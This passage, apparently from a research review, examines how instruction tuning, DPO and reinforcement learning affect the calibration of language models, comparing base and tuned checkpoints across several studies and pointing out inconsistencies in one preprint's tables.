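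They repeated the comparison by proposing each of the four options in turn and asking the model whether it was correct, using the probability of "true" as the confidence. Average ECE was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.288 for the tuned models with the template. Again, most of the increase came from the change in weights. The template raised ECE for three of the six models and lowered it for the other three.

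The researchers placed a proposed answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Tuned models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The average increase was 0.16 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

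Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidences in them should add up to 1. Depending on how the models expressed confidence, the total averaged 1.98 to 3.15 across models when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 1.35 to 2.43 when they appeared as the user's. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, the total was also higher, by 0.08 to 0.22, when the options appeared as its own answers.

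Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. Doing so reduced the average ECE for the probability of "true" from 0.288 to 0.190, still about twice the base models' error. Models that were simply deferring to users would be expected to show the opposite bias.

It is less clear that ownership explains the template's effect on option letters, because a model choosing a letter has not yet given an answer of its own. The two prompts for a stated percentage also differ in wording, since one refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer". The test did not include base models, so we can't tell from it whether post-training created the bias.

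### How the choice of measure and task affects the result

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found near-total confidence in many more instruction-tuned models, which put almost all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. They compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on MMLU and three harder sets of questions, measuring confidence as the probability of the option letter. ECE was much higher on mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, than on MMLU.

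They warn that ECE can hide this collapse when a test is easy, because a model that is nearly certain of every answer still gets a low ECE if nearly all its answers are right.

Mistral's models were the exception among the instruction-tuned models that Müller and colleagues tested. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for the Mistral family in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They tested 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their main test was a set of about 420 general-knowledge questions that psychologists had previously given to older adults.

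Moore and colleagues calculated many measures of confidence from the same probabilities. One was the probability of the chosen letter after rescaling the probabilities of the valid letters to add up to 1. This measure was well calibrated for most models, but its calibration was so poor for the instruction-tuned versions of all the Llama 2 and Mistral models that the researchers describe it as "actively anti-calibrated".

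Other measures used the entropy over the whole vocabulary, the most probable tokens or the answer letters. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads its probability over many. Many of these measures also became significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning. The tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.1, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were poorly calibrated on almost all of them, but every model had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure.

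That last result offers limited reassurance, because with so many measures to choose from, one may fit a given model by luck. Entropy also doesn't measure the probability that an answer is right. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens guesses evenly among four letters, its entropy is only 13% of the maximum for that vocabulary. This converts to a confidence of 0.87, but the model's accuracy is 25%. A change in the ECE of such a measure may therefore have little to do with how well the model judges its answers.

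Moore and colleagues also asked the models the general-knowledge questions without answer options, and human judges marked the replies. Calibration was good across the groups of measures, and some measures improved after instruction tuning. Accuracy fell significantly, so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. The measures were either averaged over the reply's tokens or taken from its first token, and the questions needed answers of only a few words, so the result may not extend to longer text.

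*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) also reports exceptions to the usual pattern, on the related task of identifying what a user's request is meant to achieve. It calculates confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the generated label. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in five of the eight model pairs and improved it in three. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

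Llama 3.1 8B was another of the three models whose calibration improved with tuning, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had found that its calibration got worse on MMLU. The difference is largely due to the base model, whose ECE was 0.396 on intent classification and 0.066 on MMLU. Uncertainty about the answer format could explain this gap, because a base model with no examples to follow may assign little probability to a label. If so, tuning improved calibration on intent classification mainly by teaching the model how to respond. The sample was only 500 requests from one data set, but it shows that base models do not start out well calibrated on every task.

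### Differences between a base model and its chat version

Comparing one released base model with its chat version shows how their calibration differs but not why, because the developer may have changed the training data, the algorithm, the number of stages and the length of training between the two. Tuning the weights raised ECE by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B. Differences in any of those training choices, or between the base models, could explain the gap between the two increases.

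The same problem affects claims about particular methods. Tian and colleagues attribute the loss in Llama-2-70B to RLHF, but Meta also applied supervised fine-tuning to the chat version, and the comparison doesn't include a checkpoint between the two stages. Zephyr's sharp rise in confidence during DPO doesn't show that DPO is worse than PPO, because Zephyr and Alpaca-Farm started from different base models and used different data.

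Among reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, Müller and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all their probability on one letter, like most instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probabilities more and were about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. The results varied more by provider than by model size or architecture. The researchers suspect the training recipes are the reason, but they could not inspect them and call this a hypothesis.

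Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared released base models with their tuned versions on MMLU and found the tuned versions overconfident, even though each developer had used different training data. To hold the data fixed, they then fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral base models on one data set from the Tülu 3 project. Supervised fine-tuning alone made calibration significantly worse. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy, though it helped the smaller Llama models much less. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore damage calibration without any preference training, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the loss in a released chat model comes from that stage.

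## Base and chat models compared on short written answers

When a model writes an answer instead of choosing an option letter, many strings can express the same answer. Post-training can change the probability of a string and the probability of the answer by different amounts, so whether a tuned model looks better or worse calibrated than its base model can depend on which probability is measured.

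### The probability of a string and the probability of an answer

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. If $f$ is a rule that reduces a string $z$ to the answer it gives, then the probability of answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, f(z) = a} p(z \mid x).$$

Suppose two models face the question of who wrote *Middlemarch*, with these invented probabilities:

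| Response | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "It was George Eliot" | 0.15 | 0 |
| "Mary Ann Evans" (her real name) | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Jane Austen" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Other authors | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models give the correct author a probability of 0.60, but tuning has made the wording more uniform, which raises the probability of the most likely string from 0.35 to 0.60. If answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, the string probabilities make the base model look underconfident by 0.25 and the tuned model look perfectly calibrated. Conversely, if tuning leads a model to answer in varied full sentences, its string probabilities can fall even as the probability it gives the author rises.

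The sum usually has too many terms to calculate, so researchers estimate it by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to sample answers. Deployed systems often adjust a model's probabilities before choosing each token, for example by ruling out unlikely tokens, so the model's probability for a string is not the rate at which the system would write it.

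The two measures can differ greatly before any post-training. PaLM, a base model from Google, had an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.205 with string probability and 0.052 with agreement among samples.

### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

Cole and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, which Google made from PaLM by instruction tuning, without RLHF. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google Search. Annotators had judged some of them unambiguous and others ambiguous, such as a question about where "the new fallout game" takes place. For the ambiguous questions, the prompt included solved examples to get the model to state an interpretation before answering.

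To measure agreement, the researchers took the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and calculated the share that matched it exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

| Questions | Measure of confidence | ECE, PaLM | ECE, Flan-PaLM | AUROC, PaLM | AUROC, Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | String probability | 0.141 | 0.098 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
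| Unambiguous | Agreement | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.830 | 0.797 |
| Ambiguous | String probability | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.731 | 0.698 |
| Ambiguous | Agreement | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.821 | 0.794 |

PaLM's figures for ambiguous questions count an answer as right if it fits any reading of the question.

When string probability was the measure of confidence, instruction tuning made calibration worse on the ambiguous questions but better on the unambiguous ones, where ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.098. This differs from the paper's text, which states that instruction tuning made calibration worse by this measure.

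Measuring confidence by agreement among samples instead of string probability lowered Flan-PaLM's calibration error (ECE) on ambiguous questions from 0.356 to 0.137, close to the base model's 0.120. Most of that improvement is unrelated to tuning, since the same change lowered the base model's error from 0.316 to 0.120. Cole and colleagues note that the stated interpretations can be long, which makes string probability harder to use. Long strings have low probabilities, and if these were too low for both models, better answers would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Flan-PaLM answered 58% of the ambiguous questions correctly and the base model 45%, so Flan-PaLM's higher ECE with string probability may not be overconfidence.

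Agreement avoids that difficulty, and by this measure tuning did some harm. ECE rose by 0.034 on the unambiguous questions and 0.017 on the ambiguous ones, and AUROC fell by about 0.03 on both. These losses are small compared with those of many chat models on option letters. The gain in accuracy outweighed them when agreement was used to decide which ambiguous questions to answer. PaLM could answer 26% of these questions while staying at least 80% accurate, and Flan-PaLM could answer 53%.

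### Semantic calibration across model families

Cole and colleagues studied one pair of models, while Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured semantic calibration, taking confidence from agreement among 50 samples. This inflates the estimate less than using ten samples would. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more common one makes up 56% of the samples on average when there are 50, and 62% when there are ten.

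Grouping the answers took two steps. The first step reduced each response to a short standard form. A simple text rule handled brief answers and the final line of a chain of reasoning, while a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracted the answer from full sentences. In the second step, used for trivia and other factual questions, the same model judged whether two short forms meant the same thing, as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" do. Mathematics answers didn't need this step.

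The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Each prompt asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics questions only, a chain of thought. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the required style, and instruct models also received written instructions about the format. The researchers measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

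Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, and models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as the largest. Calibration was similar whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Wording can vary much more in a sentence, so this similarity suggests that the method measures confidence in the answer itself.

Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The paper's abstract describes the harm from reinforcement learning as systematic, but the results don't fully support this, because some instruct configurations were well calibrated and comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A small comparison of Zephyr checkpoints in the same paper gives more direct evidence about that effect.

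A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so the largest calibration error an instruct model can have depends on how hard the questions are. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error in overconfident models.

Chain of thought worsened calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. Suppose that 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The confidence is 0.6, yet the most common answer is right. If most questions follow this pattern, accuracy is close to 1 and the model looks badly underconfident. Instruct models that used chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

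A fair comparison therefore has to hold the response style fixed. If a base model answers immediately and its instruct version reasons first, the difference between them includes the effect of reasoning. Some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers excluded those responses on the mathematics sets.

Their theory offers an explanation for the effect of reasoning on calibration. To correct its confidence in an answer during pretraining, a model would have to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires an internal estimate of which answers it is likely to reach. A model often has such an estimate for a simple factual question, but it usually can't predict its own answer to a problem that takes ten lines of working.

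Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on GSM8K. For each answer style, they trained a small set of added parameters to predict the model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. The predictions were least accurate for chain of thought and for the smallest model when it wrote full sentences, which were also the cases with the largest calibration errors. This agreement with the theory is encouraging, but it rests on 15 data points from one model family and one set of questions.

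### Changing the wording of the question

A model's sampled answers can agree with each other and still depend on how the question was phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in Llama 2 7B and its chat version, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question 12 times at a temperature of 0.6, with the answers either all responding to one wording or divided evenly among up to six paraphrases. The researchers converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and measured uncertainty by how spread out these were.

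They call their result calibration but report AUROC, which is discrimination:

| Questions | Wordings | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With one wording of each question, the chat model's uncertainty was a much poorer guide to which answers were right than the base model's. Spreading the same number of samples over six wordings closed about half of that gap and hardly helped the base model. This is probably because the chat model tends to repeat its answer when the wording stays the same but sometimes changes it when the wording changes, so its answers to a single wording make it look more certain than it should.

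Cox and colleagues also calculated the share of the spread that came from differences between wordings rather than among answers to the same wording. With two wordings, the share was 0.380 for the chat model and 0.340 for the base model on TriviaQA, and 0.321 for the chat model and 0.255 for the base model on Natural Questions. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. With six wordings, however, the difference between the models shrank to 0.007 on TriviaQA and 0.012 on Natural Questions.

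The formula may explain why. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add a tiny constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator:

$$\rho = \frac{U_{\text{between}} + \epsilon}{U_{\text{total}} + 2\epsilon}.$$

When all 12 answers are the same, both spreads are zero and $\rho$ is exactly 0.5. For a model that ignores wording, Cox and colleagues expect a value of 0.167 with two wordings and 0.5 with six. If the reported shares are averages over questions, a chat model that repeats itself more often has more values of 0.5 in its average. It would look more sensitive than its base model with two wordings but not with six, even if wording had no effect on it. The AUROC results don't have this problem and are the better evidence that the chat model is more sensitive.

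The loss of AUROC matters because rescaling the chat model's uncertainty scores would not restore it. With one wording, the loss was 0.08 on TriviaQA and 0.10 on Natural Questions, about three times the loss in Flan-PaLM. RLHF may explain the larger loss, since Llama 2's chat version went through it as well as supervised fine-tuning, but the two pairs of models also differ in size and developer.

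### High-confidence errors in five model pairs

*The Alignment Paradox*, a September 2026 preprint by Huang, Li and colleagues (not the group that tested label smoothing), reports by far the largest calibration losses on short written answers. It compares five base models with their instruct versions on 22,267 questions. About 12,500 come from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and the rest come from TriviaQA.

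The models always picked the most probable token. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length but still reflects only one string. They set the threshold for a high-confidence error at 0.95. This is less strict than it sounds, because a three-token answer reaches it with a string probability of 0.86 and an eleven-token answer with 0.57.

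The table gives each value for the base model first, then for the instruct model. The fourth column can be calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers at or above the threshold.

| Model | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | Wrong among answers at 0.95 or above | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.523 → 0.416 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.459 → 0.379 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
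| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.553 → 0.456 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.577 → 0.476 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.510 → 0.434 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Wrong answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. This is partly because the instruct models gave two to four times as many answers at that confidence, and partly because the share of those answers that were wrong was three to ten times as high. The base models' most confident answers were wrong about as often as their confidence implied, while the instruct models' were wrong far more often.

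Lower accuracy also accounts for part of the increase in ECE. Mistral Nemo's ECE rose by 0.247 while its accuracy fell by 0.101. If the instruct model was overconfident at every confidence level, about two fifths of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence.

Faulty marking probably does not explain the errors. Two annotators checked 500 high-confidence errors, 100 from each family, and confirmed 493 as real mistakes. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68% of the errors from Mistral's instruct model and 72% of those from Qwen3 8B's persisted. Drawing more answers to the same question would not expose the errors that persisted, but the paraphrase study suggests that rewording the question might expose some.

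### The template test and the preprint's conflicting figures

Huang and colleagues next removed the chat template to find out how much of the increase comes from the tuned weights. The counts of high-confidence errors were:

| Model | Base | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, no template | Share of the increase that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
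| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Removing the template eliminated most of the instruct models' increase in high-confidence errors over the base models in Llama and Qwen, and about half of it in Mistral. The instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

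The test also changed more than the template. According to the main text, the instruct model's prompt without the template is identical to the base model's, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The base model's prompt includes an instruction to give only the name and two solved examples, while the instruct model's contains only the question. Without the instruction and examples, the instruct model may write longer answers, and the extra words can pull its average token probability below 0.95 even when it gives the name the same probability. The test may therefore understate the effect of the weights.

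A more serious problem is that the preprint's tables are inconsistent. Accuracy falls after tuning in all five pairs in the main results, but rises in all five in a breakdown by data set. For Mistral 7B, the main results show a drop from 52% to 42%, while combining the two data sets in the breakdown gives a rise from 36% to 48%.

The error counts conflict too. Mistral 7B's base model makes 97 high-confidence errors in the main results but 63 in both the breakdown and the template test. A table of training checkpoints gives 186, which doesn't contradict these counts because it is for an earlier release of Mistral 7B, the one used to train Zephyr. An appendix gives 1,615 for an "unaligned base model", which is probably the instruct model from which further training started. For Qwen3 8B, the errors increase 35-fold in the main results and 10-fold in the breakdown. Oddly, the increases range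 from 10.0 to 35.4 times in both the main results and the template test, but with different models at the two ends.

Some rows in the breakdown may be mislabeled. The breakdown gives Mistral's instruct model an accuracy of 47.6%, 1,630 high-confidence errors and an ECE of 0.282 over the two data sets, but elsewhere the preprint reports the same figures for the instruct model after an additional round of DPO.

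The breakdown also contains figures that are hard to believe. On PopQA, it gives Mistral's base model an accuracy of 0.285 and an ECE of 0.045. ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can be at most 0.330. But 24% of the answers have a confidence of 0.95 or more, so the rest must average at most 0.13. A three-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.13 has a string probability of about 0.002, which is implausibly low for a model that always picks its most probable token. The main results don't imply such extreme values, so they are somewhat more credible. The template test uses the same base and instruct counts as the breakdown and shares its problems.

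Despite these conflicts, high-confidence errors increase at least tenfold in every table that compares released base models with their instruct versions under the chat template, and ECE rises in every pair for which the preprint reports it. Because of the conflicts, the exact size of the increase is uncertain, and so is whether accuracy rose or fell. The preprint also can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from the weights. The option-letter comparison by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense remains the better evidence on that question.

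## One model followed from base to SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Some developers of open models publish the weights from after each stage of post-training, as well as the base and chat versions. Researchers can ask every checkpoint the same questions and see at which stage calibration got worse.

Each step still changes both the training objective and the data. If calibration worsens between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the cause may be the DPO loss or the preference pairs the developer chose, and separating the two requires training runs designed for research. The order of the stages also matters, because DPO normally starts from a model that SFT has already changed, and the same DPO training might harm a base model's calibration more or less. Checkpoints therefore show when calibration worsened in one recipe, but they don't establish what a method does in general.

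### Zephyr: most of the loss comes with DPO

Zephyr is a chat model built on Mistral 7B. Its SFT stage used UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 dialogues, and its DPO stage used UltraFeedback, a collection of preference judgements. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the semantic calibration of the base model, an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint. They describe the DPO model as "significantly miscalibrated" and the other two as better calibrated. By that description, most of the loss in calibration happened during DPO, though SFT may have caused some of it.

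Their main comparison used answers in full sentences, and they repeated it with short answers and, for mathematics, chains of thought. He et al. had likewise found that Zephyr's confidence in option letters rose only during DPO. The two studies measured confidence in very different ways, so the pattern probably isn't an artefact of either method.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by the loss functions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of a certain simple kind would lower its cross-entropy loss on those questions. The adjustment looks only at the model's confidence in its leading answer. It then scales the probability of every string that expresses that answer up or down by the same factor, and renormalizes. Suppose a model gives its leading answers a confidence of $c$ and a share $a$ of them are right. The best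 adjustment then lowers the loss per question by

$$a \ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}.$$

When accuracy is 0.60, lowering confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 reduces cross-entropy by 0.02 nats, while lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 reduces cross-entropy by 0.56 nats. Correcting severe overconfidence therefore lowers the training loss considerably, in SFT as well as in pretraining.

The argument is less secure for SFT, though. The theorem concerns the loss on the test questions, while SFT lowers the loss on dialogues. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining data are broad enough to cover trivia and school mathematics, but it is harder to assume this of a fine-tuning set. They also attribute the good calibration of base models to developers' stopping training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. The developers of InstructGPT deliberately trained past that point during SFT.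 Zephyr's SFT model may have stayed fairly well calibrated mainly because its training didn't move it far from the base model.

DPO has no corresponding reason to correct overconfidence. Its loss depends on a margin $\Delta$, which compares how much more likely the preferred response has become, relative to the reference model, with how much more likely the rejected one has become. *The Alignment Paradox*, the preprint by Huang and colleagues, gives the slope of the loss for one pair as

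$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which always lies between 0 and 1. The slope shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

Huang and colleagues conclude from this that when a model lacks the relevant fact, DPO drives its first token towards certainty. That doesn't follow, because DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.02, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.0001. The margin grows from 0 to 4.6, but the loss doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes. DPO could still cause overconfidence in theory, but measurements are needed to show that it does.

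### Tülu 3: high-confidence errors at four stages

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B, using SFT on about 940,000 examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Huang and colleagues tested all four checkpoints on their trivia questions and counted high-confidence errors, again with a threshold of 0.95.

The multipliers, additions and shares in this table follow from the preprint's counts and percentages.

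| Checkpoint | High-confidence errors | Multiplier | Errors added | Wrong among answers at 0.95 or above | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | | | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 4.1 | 195 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 2.4 | 363 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 1.4 | 231 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

SFT multiplied confident errors by the largest factor and RLVR by the smallest. But DPO added the most errors, accounting for 46% of the total increase, compared with 29% for RLVR and 25% for SFT. SFT's multiplier is large partly because the base model made so few of these errors. The number of errors added is the better measure of how many more confident mistakes users will meet.

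The share of confident answers that are wrong is closer to a measure of calibration. In a calibrated model it would be no more than 5% at this threshold, and only the base model meets that standard. By this measure, SFT and DPO harmed calibration about equally, each raising the share by 3.5 to 4 percentage points, while RLVR raised it by just under 2.

The preprint's tables are inconsistent, and for the Llama 3.1 8B base model alone they give 38, 23 and 63 high-confidence errors. The multiplier for SFT depends heavily on the base count. It would be 6.8 with 38 base errors and 11 with 23. The number of errors SFT adds would rise only to 220 or 235, still well below the 363 that DPO adds.

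Each stage also made the model confident in more right answers. Wrong answers made up about 11% of the net increase in confident answers at the SFT stage, 17% at the DPO stage and 24% at the RLVR stage. This share could rise even if every stage raised confidence in the same way, because the first answers to pass 0.95 are the ones the base model was already fairly sure of, and later stages push up answers that started lower and are less often right. The trend alone therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is the worst of the three for each answer it makes confident.

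Entropy at the first token of the answer fell from the equivalent of an even choice among about 38 tokens to an even choice among 7. Almost half of the fall came during SFT. The preprint also reports that the gap between the two largest logits for that token grew by 0.21 during SFT, 0.31 during DPO and 0.25 during RLVR, so the two measures rank the stages differently.

Neither measures calibration. Entropy can fall because a model knows more answers, or because it has learned to start its answers with a name instead of an explanation. An ECE for each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities from overconfidence, but the stage-by-stage results don't include one.

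The step from base to SFT may also include a change of prompt. In the preprint's appendix, the base models' prompt contains two solved examples, while the tuned models' prompt uses a chat template and no examples. If the Tülu 3 comparison used these prompts, the change of prompt caused some of the fourfold rise. The effect could be large, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template accounted for about half of the increase in ECE on MMLU in Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. The later steps are easier to interpret because the SFT, DPO and RLVR models can all use the same template.

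### Why the two accounts of SFT differ

SFT appears to do almost no harm to semantic calibration in Zephyr, but in Tülu 3 it coincides with a fourfold rise in confident errors. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

The studies' results differ partly because they count different things. After SFT, 14.4% of Tülu 3's answers had a confidence of at least 0.95, and 92% of those were right. Their mean confidence must be between 0.95 and 1, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is between 0.03 and 0.08. If these answers are treated as a single bin, they add at most 0.012 to ECE. A fourfold rise in confident errors, the mistakes that matter most to someone who trusts the model's surest answers, would therefore be hard to see on a chart of overall calibration error.

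More uniform wording after SFT could also raise the string probabilities that Huang and colleagues use above 0.95 for some wrong answers, while hardly changing the agreement among samples that Nakkiran and colleagues measure.

Answer length doesn't explain the rise in Tülu 3. The average answer was 2.5 to 3.5 tokens long at every stage, probably too small a range to produce a fourfold change. Length matters a great deal for Zephyr, however, which Huang and colleagues also followed, using different SFT and DPO checkpoints from those in the semantic-calibration study:

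| Checkpoint | Mean length of right and wrong answers, in tokens | High-confidence errors | First-token entropy | Gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 and 3.2 | 186 | 3.15 | 1.59 |
| SFT | 9.6 and 12.5 | 13 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| DPO | 29.3 and 40.9 | 655 | 0.70 | 3.85 |

On these counts, SFT removed 93% of the confident errors. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the SFT model's longer answers, because the extra words in a full sentence lower the average token probability. Confident right answers fell even more steeply, from 13% of all questions to 0.4%, which supports their explanation. When they lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, 10% more than the base model's 1,341, so the apparent effect of SFT depends on the threshold.

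The preprint also cites the fall in first-token entropy as evidence that SFT had made the model surer of its answers. This evidence is stronger for Tülu 3, where the first token is usually part of the answer itself. A full sentence may open with "The", and a model can be sure of that word without being sure of the fact that follows. The gap between the top two logits shrank slightly during Zephyr's SFT, which contradicts the preprint's claim that both entropy and this gap show steady sharpening at every stage.

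The evidence on Zephyr's DPO stage is much clearer. Confident errors rose from 13 to 655 even though the answers became about three times as long. About half of the DPO model's answers hit the 32-token limit, but raising the limit to 64 only changed the share of questions with a confident error from 2.99% to 3.10%. Long answers with high average probability show that DPO made the wording more predictable, and we can't tell from the string measure how much of the extra confidence concerns the facts. The semantic-calibration results supply the missing evidence, because they don't depend on wording and still show that the DPO model is badly calibrated.

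Training data may still explain the different results on SFT. Tülu 3's SFT mixture had more than four times as many examples as Zephyr's, and the base models came from different developers. A larger and more varied mixture could sharpen a model's factual answers more than a set of dialogues does. Measuring semantic calibration at each Tülu 3 checkpoint would largely settle the question. If the SFT model were as well calibrated as its base, the rise in confident errors would mostly reflect wording and prompts. If it were less well calibrated, the argument from proper losses would have to be restricted to certain kinds of SFT data.

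### OLMo 3 and reasoning models

OLMo, another open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, would be a natural third case. Nobody seems to have published calibration figures for each training stage of OLMo 2 or OLMo 3, though there could easily be some in an appendix.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, but it measures how well the model evaluates sources. The model's score for telling coherent from incoherent descriptions of a method was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after the two RLVR rounds. Its score for spotting fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout. Neither score involves probabilities that could be checked against accuracy. But the first shows that a later stage can reverse a small loss from an earlier one, so the steady worsening in Tülu 3 may not be typical of every lineage or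 ability.

For models that reason before they answer, the result also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares SFT, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation at different points in the chain of thought. The model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but after it finished, its confidence was the most useful of the three for identifying reliable chains of reasoning. The SFT model's confidence in good and bad completed chains overlapped, which made them hard to separate. The reinforcement learning model therefore discriminated well after reasoning, though a model can do so and still be overconfident. The Tülu 3 counts come from direct answers of about three tokens, and the results for the RLVR stage might differ if the model could reason first.

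## Experiments that compare SFT, PPO and DPO directly

Researchers who train the models themselves can hold either the data or the training method fixed, which they can't do with released checkpoints. Few have compared SFT, PPO and DPO this way, and most of them started with a model that was already overconfident, so their results are weak evidence about how the same training affects a well-calibrated model.

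### Instruction tuning LLaMA-7B

Zhu and colleagues are the exception, because they started from a base model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. They tuned it on two sets of instructions and responses, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which they took about 11,000 single exchanges in English. They cut the sets to the same size when comparing them, and each run made three passes (epochs) through the data.

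They also compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

Three tests measured calibration before and after tuning. The model had to predict a token at a random position in ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, or the option letter on an MMLU question. In each test, confidence was the probability of the token the model ranked highest. The results appear as a bar chart without values, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

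Instruction tuning generally raised ECE on all three tests, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Three choices affected the damage:

- Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm, and OpenAssistant did less.
- More epochs usually made calibration worse. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA-7B itself, but it lost this advantage in later epochs.
- LoRA limited the loss. With LoRA, further epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001, while the fully tuned models became visibly worse.

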